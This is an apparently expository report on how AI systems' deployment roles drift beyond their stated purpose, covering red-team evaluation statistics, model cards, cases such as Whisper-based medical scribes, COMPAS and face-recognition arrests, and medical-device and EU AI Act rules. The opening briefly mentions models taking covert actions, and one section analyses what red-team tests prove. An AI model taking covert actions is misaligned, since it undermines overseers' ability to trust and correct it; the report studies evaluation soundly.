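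The change need not make a system less safe. In some work, developers trained models to reason about written safety rules before answering, and the models then complied with fewer harmful requests and took fewer covert actions. But whether a scaffold helps or harms, someone has to test each combination of model and scaffold, because results with one scaffold may not apply to another. Developers can't test every combination themselves once they let customers build their own agents on a model.

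### What a clean red-team test supports

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system cause harm, so that its developers can find weaknesses before others do. In the simplest form, testers send a fixed list of harmful requests and count the harmful replies. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model gives no harmful replies to the 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used list, the 95% upper limit on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

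How much this should reassure us depends on the harm rate we are worried about. For each rate, the table shows how likely a model with that rate would be to pass all 520 requests by luck. It also shows how much a clean result lowers the odds that the model has that rate rather than half that rate.

| Harm rate | Chance of a clean result anyway | Odds of this rate, rather than half of it, fall by a factor of |
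|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 13.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 1.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 1.03 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 1.003 |

A clean result is therefore strong evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 100 but almost no evidence about a rate of 1 in 10,000. Kaur uses this to defend benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless. A clean result provides more evidence than a single harmful reply would when the concern is a harm rate of 1 in 100, but far less when the concern is a much rarer harm.

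The calculation treats the 520 requests as independent, but test authors often write many variations on a few templates. If the requests come in groups of 25 and replies within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the test provides about as much information as 150 independent requests.

Skilled testers who adapt to the model's replies can learn more from fewer attempts. In Kaur's illustration, a team's procedure would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one full attempt fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. But if the procedure would also succeed against 85% of safe models, the same failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A high success rate against unsafe models is therefore not enough to make a procedure informative. Testers need to try it on models they already know to be unsafe and estimate how often it would succeed against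 safe ones.

These limits apply to requests like those in the test. If users of a new service send different requests, the 0.57% limit doesn't apply unless there is a separate reason to expect similar results. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On a standard measure of textual similarity, the benchmark requests scored more than three times as high against one another as against the real messages. However, the real messages came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still be close to what attackers write.

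The unit of the test also matters, especially when a chatbot becomes an agent. If the 0.57% limit applied to each step an agent takes, and steps went wrong independently, up to 25% of 50-step tasks could include at least one harmful step. The real figure may well be far lower, since most steps in ordinary work give an agent little opportunity to do harm. To measure it, testers would have to run whole tasks with the agent's actual tools and permissions, and count each task as one trial.

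## Intended-use statements and cases where use went beyond them

A red-team result applies only to requests like those tested, so before reusing a model, an organisation has to find out what its developers built and tested it for. Developers record this in an intended-use statement, which sets out what a system is for, who should use it and in what setting.

### What a model card asks for

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish a document of one or two pages, called a model card, with every model they release. Its section on intended use has three parts:

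- primary intended uses, such as recognising plants anywhere in the world or only in the Pacific Northwest;
- primary intended users, such as hobbyists or businesses;
- out-of-scope uses, meaning related jobs that someone might mistakenly try the model on.

The last part imitates the warning labels on food and toys. One sample warning, "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word), is specific enough for a user to check in seconds.

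Other sections of the card cover test results, how the developer measured them and for which groups of people. Together they describe most of a deployment role, but the template has no entry for the comparator, so a developer can complete the card without mentioning what the model would replace.

### How often developers fill it in

*Learning From the Best* (2026) provides the newest count, based on 18 popular model cards on Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing AI models. A keyword search found that 12 of the cards had a section on at least one of intended use, limitations, risks and misuse. It found no such section in the other six.

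Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) give a finer breakdown in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*. They started with the 1,000 most popular models on the site and kept only long English cards for original models, one per organisation. They sorted the text of the remaining 48 cards into a version of Mitchell's template and counted what was missing.

| Part of the card | Cards that left it empty |
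|---|---|
| Primary intended uses | 0 of 48 |
| Primary intended users | 14 (29%) |
| Out-of-scope uses | 19 (40%) |
| Factors the developer evaluated, such as groups or conditions | 27 (56%) |
| Results for combinations of groups | 44 (92%) |
| Decision thresholds | 45 (94%) |

All 48 developers described their model's intended uses, but two in five did not describe its out-of-scope uses, which matter more to someone considering a new role for the model. The sample also makes the field's documentation look better than it is, because it includes only model cards with at least 1,000 words, and just 231 of the 926 popular English cards were that long.

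Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found that a similar share of 100 cards, roughly 60%, listed out-of-scope uses. They also found usage information under 97 different headings, so a reader who searches a card for one heading may miss a warning under another.

The oldest of these audits, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), covers far more models than the others, with 32,111 cards from 2022. Developers had filled in a section on limitations in 17.4% of the cards, and only 8.1% of the completed sections on uses mentioned misuse. The later figures are higher, but the later samples consist mostly of popular or carefully documented models, so the difference doesn't show that practice has improved. Among the 100 most downloaded models in the 2022 data, 39% already had a section on limitations.

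Some developers had published material relevant to out-of-scope uses in a research paper without copying it to the model's card. Toma and colleagues built a tool that drafts a card from a model's files, and it left the out-of-scope uses section empty for 16 of the 48 models. When they withheld the research papers for the 26 models that had one, the tool left that section empty for 19 of them. A tool can collect such material, but it can't report a limit that the developer never considered.

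### System cards and usage policies

Leading developers now publish much longer documents, often called system cards, that cover a whole product and its safeguards. Mamirov and colleagues compared these documents for five leading models of late 2025, highlighting evidence that included OpenAI's tests by outside red teams, Anthropic's studies of agents and Meta's reporting of its environmental footprint. System cards contain far more evidence than model cards, but most of the highlighted evidence concerns dangers that could arise in many jobs. Such tests could show a hospital how well a model resists misuse, but not whether it can take a patient's history.

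Developers tend to put rules about particular jobs in a usage policy, which lists the uses they forbid or restrict. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) includes an indicator for whether developers disclose which model behaviours they permit, restrict and prohibit.

Usage policies are uncommon for open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, but only 106 had a usage policy that the researchers could find through the card or licence. Alibaba has a policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19% of the sample, but didn't mention it in their cards or licences. More popular models did not have more thorough documentation.

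Chae and colleagues also doubt that many of these policies bind anyone. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a user could reach only through a link. Most of the 500 models carry standard open-source licences, which give everyone a broad right to use the model and don't allow a list of forbidden uses. Developers also usually can't see what people do with a model after downloading it.

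The wording of these statements is often too vague to help even a reader who wants to comply. Chae and colleagues give the example of a warning that a model "may generate harmful content", with no explanation of how the developer tested for this or when it happens. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found that even cards recommended as good examples usually discuss bias and performance limits but lack a full risk assessment.

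### Whisper in medical notes

Whisper is a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022. Its model card on Hugging Face's *Whisper* page includes parts of OpenAI's original card. The developers intend it mainly for AI researchers but expect other developers to find it useful too. They recommend against using it in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and strongly advise users to test it in their own setting first. They also say it may produce text that nobody spoke.

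In October 2024, Burke and Schellmann reported in *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper. The tool transcribes and summarises consultations so that clinicians spend less time on notes. Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits. Clinicians had to edit and approve each note, but Nabla deleted the recording, so they could check the note only against their memory.

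In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) measured how often Whisper invents text. They ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper once in April 2023 and again in early May. The recordings came from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. Because invented text tends to differ from one run to the next, they looked for transcripts that disagreed and checked them by hand.

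Whisper invented text for 187 of the recordings, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the faulty transcripts as harmful, because they contained things like violence, false statements about someone's health or made-up names. In one, a speaker described a boy with an umbrella and Whisper added that he had killed people. The true rate was probably higher, since the method missed any invented text that was the same in both transcripts of a recording.

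Each recording was about a sentence long, so a rate of 1.4% per recording can mean a high rate per consultation. If a consultation contained 100 sentences and Whisper made errors independently at that rate, about three in four transcripts would include some invented text. This estimate is rough, because the recordings came from interviews rather than consultations and Nabla had modified the model.

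Silence seems to make the problem worse. People with aphasia paused more, and recordings with longer silences were more likely to produce transcripts with invented text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, wrote text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech. Medical consultations also include silences, such as when the doctor examines the patient.

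Word error rate, the usual measure of accuracy, doesn't distinguish these errors from trivial ones. It is the number of wrong, added and missing words divided by the number of words spoken. If a doctor and patient speak 1,000 words, a false five-word sentence about a drug adds half a percentage point, the same as five trivial one-word errors. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends reporting invented text separately. Using transcripts from October 2023, the paper also found that six popular services, including Whisper, all had word error rates 6 to 10 percentage points higher for people with aphasia than for the control group. A stroke clinic, which treats people with aphasia, therefore could not have relied on average accuracy for ordinary speech to predict how well these services would work for its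 patients.

Nabla defended its product by saying that it differs from the Whisper that OpenAI released. The company says on its website that it knew about Whisper's limitations and spent three years and $5 million training its own version on 7,000 hours of medical conversations. Health-ISAC, an organisation that shares security information among health companies, agreed in its newsletter *Hacking Healthcare* (2024) that a retrained model need not have the faults of the original. This is correct, but for the same reason, evidence of Whisper's strengths doesn't automatically apply to Nabla's version.

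Nabla (2024) then ran its model on the 187 recordings for which Whisper had invented text and reported that it was "immune" to the problem. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Whisper itself failed on only 12 of those recordings when Koenecke and colleagues tried them again in December 2023. Nabla's model may also fail in new ways that only fresh recordings could reveal. Even if the 187 recordings had been chosen at random, finding no invented text would be compatible with a true rate of 1.6%, slightly higher than Whisper's original rate. The same caution applies to Koenecke's finding that five competitors invented nothing on these recordings, since the researchers had selected the recordings for Whisper's failures.

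Fox reports in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say* that OpenAI responded by pointing to its documents. Its usage policies prohibit certain high-stakes uses for customers who access Whisper through OpenAI's service, while the model card only recommends against high-risk use for people who download it. The downloadable version has the kind of open-source licence that Chae and colleagues consider incompatible with limits on use.

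These tools, known as AI scribes, have continued to spread. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that the patient group Healthwatch England found errors in drugs and diagnoses in records that AI scribes helped write. Twenty-seven such products were in use, and none was regulated as a medical device. They may not all be built on Whisper, but these are the kind of errors that matter most in this role.

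### COMPAS at sentencing

COMPAS is a program that uses a questionnaire to score how likely a person is to commit another crime. The American company Northpointe (now Equivant) built it to help corrections departments choose supervision and treatment. Wisconsin's corrections department included the scores in the reports that judges read before sentencing, with a caution that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone.

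Eric Loomis denied taking part in a 2013 drive-by shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges arising from it. COMPAS had rated him high risk. The judge cited the rating as one reason for refusing probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. The judge later said the sentence would have been the same without the score.

In another Wisconsin case, the score does seem to have changed the sentence. ProPublica reported in 2016 that a judge rejected a plea deal for Paul Zilly of a year in jail, and sentenced him to two years in prison after seeing his scores. Tim Brennan, one of COMPAS's creators, testified on appeal that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the sentence to 18 months and said this was probably what Zilly would have received without COMPAS.

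The evidence for using COMPAS in sentencing was thin. Nobody had completed a study of how well it predicted reoffending in Wisconsin. ProPublica's analysis of a Florida county found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that people with the same score reoffended at similar rates regardless of race. Both findings can be true when the groups' overall rates of reoffending differ.

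Even a perfectly accurate score would have given the judge only part of the basis for a sentence, which also depends on how serious the crime was and what prison would achieve. A supervision officer may take a high score as a reason to offer someone more help, but a judge can take the same score as a reason for a longer sentence. A study of the score's accuracy can't show which response is right.

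Loomis appealed, and in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence in *State v. Loomis*. The court allowed judges to consider the scores, but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required every report containing a score to include written warnings, including one that COMPAS was developed for decisions that corrections departments make after sentencing. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

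### Face recognition and arrests

Police departments that search photographs with face recognition commonly describe a match as an investigative lead, which officers must confirm with other evidence. In Robert Williams's case, the report that Detroit detectives received stated in capital letters that the match was an investigative lead, not a positive identification, and did not justify an arrest.

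The detectives put Williams's old driving-licence photograph in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who had seen the theft only on video and picked him out. In January 2020 police arrested Williams in front of his family for stealing watches, which he had not done, and held him for about 30 hours.

Tests of face recognition support its use for producing leads, but they don't show that a match alone justifies an arrest, since a search of a large gallery can return several lookalikes. A photo line-up adds less than it seems to, because the software has already picked out someone who resembles the culprit, and a witness is likely to notice the resemblance even if the person is innocent. Checking where the suspect was at the time of the crime would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the face.

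In January 2025 The Washington Post reported on records it had examined from 23 police departments. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime. Most of these arrests violated the departments' own policies. The newspaper also counted at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide. The 15 departments include any that made such an arrest at least once, so the count doesn't show how often a search leads to one. Many other departments keep no detailed records or don't release them.

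In a 2024 settlement, Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up. New York police were not bound by that policy. In April 2025 they arrested Trevis Williams after a search listed him among several possible matches and the victim chose his photograph. The New York Times reported that he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

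### Doctors and general-purpose chatbots

In the European Union, software intended for diagnosis or treatment must pass a formal assessment before clinicians use it. ChatGPT had not been through one when doctors in Sweden began using it for clinical work. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) describes what the doctors used it for, based on written survey answers from 357 doctors in the winter of 2023–24.

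The researchers asked how AI had changed doctors' work, and some doctors volunteered that they used ChatGPT, mostly through personal accounts and on their own devices. The researchers had not planned to study unauthorised tools, but they then restarted their analysis with this as the subject. All the participants already used some form of AI, so the survey can't show how common the practice was among Swedish doctors.

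Some doctors asked ChatGPT for possible diagnoses when a patient's symptoms were puzzling or the condition might be rare. One entered a patient's history and test results with identifying details removed. Another had it turn complicated radiology reports into letters patients could understand. Others used it to keep up with research or wrote their own tools out of curiosity.

These uses need different evidence to justify them. A doctor who has read a radiology report can compare the letter with it and correct any mistakes. A doctor asking about an unfamiliar rare disease has much less to check the answer against. One participant reported that ChatGPT worked better in English than in Swedish for symptoms that were hard to interpret, so even a good test in English would have overstated how well it worked in the doctors' own language. Nobody in the survey measured whether patients were better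 or worse off.

The doctors did see risks, and one worried that younger colleagues would rely on AI instead of gaining clinical experience and might eventually be unable to make decisions without it. Today's models are far more capable than those of early 2024, which strengthens the case for using them but probably also makes it more tempting to rely on them.

Petersson and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not rely on prohibition alone, because the tools filled gaps in what hospitals provided. This seems right, also because a ban would give doctors a reason to hide their use of the tools, and hospitals can't collect evidence about use they don't know about.

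### How use drifts away from the statement

The cases show several routes to role creep, which differ in who makes the change.

| Route | Example | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to save time or money | Health systems adopting AI scribes | Managers |
| A supplier's upgrade | Cass adding generative answers to Tessa | The supplier |
| Users' own choice | Swedish doctors consulting ChatGPT | Individual staff |
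| A buyer who never sees the card | Clinics buying a product built on Whisper | Nobody in particular |
| Output passed to someone with more power | COMPAS scores reaching judges | The recipient |

Use beyond the stated purpose is easiest to notice when it comes from pressure to save time or money, because someone has to approve a purchase. But the organisation may measure only the saving and never check whether the notes are correct.

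The supplier decides whether to upgrade the system, but the customer holds the evidence from before the upgrade and can't reassess it without knowing about the change.

Staff who choose a tool themselves may have good reasons, and each may use it only occasionally, but the hospital can still end up with a clinical system it never bought or tested.

Nabla knew about Whisper's limitations, but a clinic that bought Nabla's product had little reason to look up Whisper's model card and could miss its warnings. Warnings can also weaken as they pass from one company to another. The *openai-whisper-large* page in Microsoft's model catalogue has a summary, labelled as generated by ChatGPT, that advises using Whisper "with caution in high-risk domains". The original card recommends against such use. A developer who read only the catalogue would think medical use was acceptable with some care.

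In the COMPAS and face-recognition cases, the software produced the same kind of output as before, and someone with the power to detain people acted on it. Both outputs came with a warning. A score or a match is easy to pass on, and each recipient may assume the previous one checked it.

### Shifting blame or exposing misuse

Critics can argue that intended-use statements mainly protect the people who write them. The Whisper card gives them some support. The card acknowledges that nobody can restrict a released model to "intended" uses, and OpenAI pointed to the card when reporters asked about hospitals. A developer can benefit from wide adoption and still cite the statement when something goes wrong. Similarly, the police label makes an arrest the officer's mistake, even if the department has never checked whether officers follow the rule.

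A developer has a fair reason to leave some testing to its customers. OpenAI couldn't test Whisper in every clinic, and a hospital knows its own patients and has access to their consultations. Advising customers to test a model locally becomes an excuse only if the developer knows they are skipping the test and takes no reasonable steps to address it.

The opposing argument is that an intended-use statement helps people identify misuse, and the cases support this too. Burke and Schellmann could show that hospitals were going against OpenAI's advice because OpenAI had published it. The Washington Post could compare arrests with police departments' own policies. Robert Williams's lawyers could point to a warning that the detectives had received but not followed. In the Swedish survey, by contrast, the hospitals had no record of what their doctors were using ChatGPT for, and researchers found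 out by accident.

But the people who noticed were mostly reporters, researchers and defendants, after the system was in use. The organisations that had the statements did not stop themselves. Some developers may also write model cards partly to attract users. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and downloads rose moderately compared with similar models. This suggests cards matter to people choosing a model, though it doesn't show that anyone reads the section on out-of-scope uses.

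A vague intended-use statement leaves more room for argument than a specific one. Whisper's model card warns about "decision-making contexts", but one could argue that a scribe only writes notes and the doctor makes the decisions. If the card had instead warned against transcribing consultations unless someone keeps the recording and compares a sample of notes with it, Nabla's deletion of the audio would clearly have gone against the advice. Any clinic could have spotted the conflict before buying.

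A specific statement also exposes the developer to more criticism, because others can test whether it is true. Vague wording protects the developer against almost any complaint but leaves users with almost nothing to check. Even a precise warning can fail, as the one in capital letters on the Detroit report did, if nobody with the authority to stop a use is responsible for checking that use against the statement.

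## What regulators require when the intended use changes

The maker of a medical device takes on legal duties when it states what the device is for, whereas a model card mostly gives advice. UK law calls this statement the intended purpose. It determines whether a product counts as a medical device, which risk class it belongs to, how much evidence the maker must provide and what the maker must monitor after launch, according to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) from the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Makers can usually self-certify devices in Class I, the lowest of four risk classes, but need an outside organisation called an Approved Body to assess devices in higher classes.

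A role change can therefore bring a product under device law, or move it into a higher class, even if the software stays the same. Because the duties depend on the stated purpose, companies have a reason to state it modestly.

### Evidence of what a product is for

US regulators can look beyond a company's own claims about what a device is for. Under 21 CFR 801.4, reproduced in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), a device's intended use depends on the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from labels, advertisements and statements, and from the product's design and how the company distributes it. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021) quotes the FDA's explanation that a product's characteristics have long been relevant. If a company sells a "wellness companion" with a form for entering blood-test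 results and drug doses, the form could count as evidence of a medical purpose, whatever the label says.

A company's knowledge that people use its product for something else can also help to show intent. But if the FDA has authorised a device or exempted it from premarket notification, knowing that healthcare providers use it off-label is not enough by itself. This exception doesn't mention patients' use of a device, or products that the FDA has neither authorised nor exempted, so it seems to offer little protection to the developer of a general chatbot who knows that many users ask it for diagnoses.

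A distributor that intends a device for a different use from the manufacturer's must supply labelling for the new use.

### When a specific use counts as a new one

Most devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For a new intended use, the maker may instead need premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device is safe and effective for that use.

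FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998) explains how the agency decides whether a specific use falls within a general one it has already cleared. Its past decisions show that a specific use is not always covered, even when the device can perform it. For example, a laser cleared for cutting soft tissue can also cut a cornea, but that ability does not by itself bring cutting corneas within the clearance.

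| Device | Cleared use | Proposed use | New intended use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for factor VII, a clotting protein | Measure it in patients with a known or suspected deficiency | Predict stroke in adults without symptoms | Yes |
| Test for *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium | Patients with known or suspected ulcers | Children with known or suspected ulcers | No |
| Ultrasound | Examine soft tissue | Help distinguish benign from malignant breast lesions | Yes |
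| Ultrasound | Examine soft tissue | Show small structures such as tendons and nerves | No |
| Excimer laser | Cut soft tissue | Correct short sight | Yes |
| CO2 laser | Resurface skin | Remove wrinkles | No |

The factor VII test would measure the protein just as accurately in its new role. But a high-risk result could lead to invasive tests for a healthy person, far more people would take the test, and little published evidence linked the result to stroke. The children's ulcer test, by contrast, raised no new risks that the FDA knew of, and doctors had plenty of experience with it in different age groups.

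The FDA weighs seven factors in these decisions. It considers new risks, the effect on public health, existing knowledge, whether the old measures of success still apply, whether the new use needs another product alongside the device, and whether design changes make the device less suitable for its other uses. It also considers whether the device is a tool for the doctor or the treatment itself. Suction devices, for example, originally removed tissue and fluid during operations. When makers wanted to sell them for liposuction, suction became the purpose of the operation, and the patients were healthy people who wanted to look different. No controlled trial had tested that outcome, so the FDA required premarket approval. The role of the hospital's message-drafting model would change in a similar way if it began answering patients itself instead of helping clinicians write replies.

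These decisions can also favour reuse. The FDA let condom makers extend a general claim about preventing sexually transmitted diseases to HIV through the easier 510(k) route, despite concerns about the effectiveness data. It did so because the mechanism was identical, the safety record was established and the potential benefit to public health was large. The agency notes that it clears the vast majority of 510(k) requests for a specific use, some after seeing clinical data, and that its examples over-represent refusals.

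According to RegDesk's summary, later FDA guidance highlights changes such as those from diagnosis to screening, adults to children, hospital to home, and periodic to continuous monitoring. These cover much of what defines a deployment role. However, neither this list nor the seven factors of 1998 include a change of comparator, and the model card template also omits it.

Evidence may be limited even for the original role. epocrates' *AI medical device clearance skips outcomes data* (2026) describes a study of 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes that patients experience directly, such as death or readmission to hospital. These counts exclude tests that makers never registered or published. Still, many makers would have little public evidence of how their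 devices affect patients to carry over to a new role.

### Updates agreed in advance

AI devices need frequent updates, and fully reviewing each update would be slow. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes an alternative in which the maker submits planned changes for review in advance. The maker can then carry out the covered updates without a new application for each, although some modifications still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

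The planned changes must keep the device within its intended use. For example, a maker could plan to retrain a diagnostic model on new images, but generally couldn't use the plan to turn the model into a screening test for healthy people. Having a plan therefore doesn't remove the need for new evidence when the system's role changes.

The UK published draft regulations for similar plans in 2026. They apply only to products that an Approved Body oversees, so they exclude Class I devices. The MHRA also found that the type of technical change doesn't determine how much it matters. One of its examples was DeepX AI, which helps sort skin lesions by their risk of cancer. If a clinic stopped having a clinician confirm the results, the risks and legal class might change even though the model stayed the same.

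### A wellness coach that explains blood tests

DeepX AI was one of seven products in the second phase of the MHRA's AI Airlock, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The Airlock is a regulatory sandbox where companies and regulators test together how well existing rules handle difficult cases.

Another participant, the British company Numan, provides medical weight-loss treatment through an app. The app includes Nu, an AI coach that gives advice on diet, exercise and habits. Numan considers Nu a wellness product, outside device law, but was thinking of letting it explain users' blood-test results. The company's account in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) describes four versions that it put to a workshop in February 2026:

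1. general lifestyle advice, with no clinical or structured personal data;
2. advice based on the user's diet, sleep, activity or weight;
3. support based on blood tests that a clinician has reviewed;
4. the same, with a memory of earlier conversations and advice tailored to the user over time.

Participants were fairly comfortable with the first two but saw the third as much closer to a medical device, because Nu would interpret a particular person's clinical data. Memory added to the concern, since a coach that follows someone's iron levels for months starts to resemble medical monitoring. Each feature might seem harmless on its own, so the MHRA recommends that makers periodically review how their features work together.

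The workshop didn't settle exactly where explanation ends and diagnosis begins. Participants discussed the difference between telling someone their iron is low and telling them they have iron deficiency. Even the first statement can become medically significant if the coach then recommends supplements. The user's situation matters too. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is normally lifestyle advice, but some participants thought it could be medical advice for a patient taking an obesity drug.

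MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that participants considered disclaimers such as "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" insufficient. Their view depended partly on how the organisers asked. They treated disclaimers as meaningful signs of a product's purpose when discussing wording in the abstract, but gave more weight to what the product did and how people would use it when they saw a full scenario.

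Participants also thought that "You have this disease" was more likely to make a chatbot a medical device than "You may have this disease". That view fits poorly with the UK's existing classification approach, which can treat even an indicative diagnosis as direct diagnosis if the user is a member of the public. The workshop's conclusions are not MHRA policy. Its participants judged descriptions of possible products, and a planned demonstration of Nu's fourth version failed for technical reasons, so the workshop provides no evidence about how users would respond to the advice.

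### Measuring drift in a medical scribe

TORTUS, an AI scribe made by TORTUS AI, turns consultations into clinical notes and letters. The company certified it as a Class I device for documentation. Its intended purpose excludes replacing a professional's decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and users must review each note before saving it. For the Airlock, the company tested whether TORTUS stayed within that purpose.

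It measured what it called drift in four steps:

1. Software split each note into short pieces of text.
2. It compared each piece with the transcript and with any background information the clinician had typed in.
3. If neither supported the piece, the AI model GPT-5.2 answered three yes-or-no questions about it. Would it lead to a new or changed diagnosis? Would it lead someone to start, stop or change a medication? Could it plausibly affect clinical decisions in any other way?
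4. One yes was enough to count the piece as drift, and one such piece was enough to count the whole note.

One note recorded that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos at work, though nobody had said so. That could lead a doctor to miss the right diagnosis. Another note included advice the patient never received about when to seek help.

The company then tested two safeguards. One, called the Shell, finds unsupported text, removes or rewrites it, and rechecks any rewritten text. The other, the Context Guardrail, screens what clinicians type to block requests outside the product's purpose. The company ran virtual tests on simulated consultations, into which it inserted prompts such as a request for the most likely diagnosis and a treatment plan. It also ran real-world tests by rerunning real consultations in the background with the safeguards on or off, without changing the notes clinicians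 received. The main analysis of drift used 100 virtual and 580 real consultations.

| Safeguards | Virtual: text with drift | Virtual: notes with drift | Real: text with drift | Real: notes with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.2% | 56% | 2.9% | 39% |
| Shell only | 0.4% | 13% | 1.1% | 17% |
| Both | 0.3% | 10% | 1.3% | 20% |

The text figures are averages per note. For real consultations with both safeguards, the company's summary gives 1.3%, while its detailed results give 1.2%. With either figure, the Shell accounted for nearly all of the safeguards' effect in real use. The Context Guardrail helped in the virtual tests but had no significant effect on real consultations, probably because clinicians rarely typed the requests it was built to block. A company that had run only the virtual tests would have overestimated the guardrail's value.

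The remaining 20% means that a doctor who sees 25 patients a day would receive about five notes a day with at least one unsupported statement that might affect care, and would have to catch those statements in review.

It is less clear that these figures measure a change of role. The test counts only text that the consultation doesn't support, so it mostly detects invented facts. If TORTUS arranged true statements in a way that pointed to a diagnosis, the test would miss it, although that would be closer to clinical advice than a false statement about asbestos. Most of the drift also fell under the broad third question. In virtual notes with both safeguards on, the company reports drift related to diagnosis in 0.3% of notes, prescriptions in 1% and other decisions in 12%. (The last figure can't be exactly right, because the company puts the total at 10%.)

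TORTUS AI concluded that drift could move its AI scribe into "Class IIa functional territory". But the company acknowledges that a device's class depends on its intended purpose rather than its failures. The case study report's introduction likewise treats hallucinations as safety risks for makers to control. An invented fact in a note is a defect, and it doesn't give the scribe a new purpose. If a maker notices that its scribe suggests diagnoses and leaves the behaviour in place because doctors like it, the behaviour is harder to classify as a defect rather than a new purpose.

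The company ran the whole test on its own product, with its own definition of drift. The test's design partly guarantees the improvement, because it counts unsupported text, which the Shell removes. The company had planned to write the questions with the workshop's participants and have clinicians apply them, but it wrote them later and used an AI judge, partly for lack of time. Another Airlock project, on hospital discharge summaries, found that an AI judge was not enough on its own. The figures are therefore good evidence that the Shell reduces unsupported text, but weaker evidence about how often a scribe gives clinical advice.

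### Human review over time

TORTUS relies on clinicians to catch what the Shell misses. About 99% of the text in its real notes had support in the consultation, and the workshop's participants worried that such reliability would lead clinicians to check less carefully, which they called a "reliance bias paradox". This safeguard could weaken even if the product stays the same, as it could with drivers who come to trust Tesla's software.

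This was the participants' judgement, and the Airlock didn't measure how carefully anyone checked notes. It still led the MHRA to recommend that makers monitor whether human review remains meaningful, perhaps by recording how long users spend on a note and how much they edit. Both measures are ambiguous, because clinicians may also spend less time and edit less when the notes get better. Planting a few known errors would be a more direct check, but it would have to be done in a test where the errors couldn't reach a patient's record.

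It also matters what the AI scribe is compared with. Clinicians who advised the MHRA said they couldn't guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own transcription. A scribe that makes occasional errors might therefore be no worse than the doctor it assists, although the kinds of error may differ.

### Changing the purpose under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies intended purpose well beyond medicine. It defines this as the use the provider intends for a system, including the context and conditions given in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The intended purpose helps determine whether a system is high-risk, as many systems for recruitment, education or credit are. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, testing, data, human oversight and accuracy.

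Purpose can determine whether a use is legal. Mukundan and colleagues point out that the Act bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer might be allowed to use such software to detect tired drivers, but couldn't then use it to find out which staff were unhappy.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk becomes its legal provider and takes on the provider's duties. The rule explicitly includes general-purpose systems, so an employer that sets an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants could have to do the work that the Act normally requires of a developer. The original provider must supply information and help unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so a list of out-of-scope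 uses can change who has to produce the evidence.

This sensibly puts the duty on whoever makes the change, but many of those organisations have never had to test an AI system. The rule also doesn't apply to a role change that stays outside the high-risk categories, even if people come to depend on the system much more. Under the Act, most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment.

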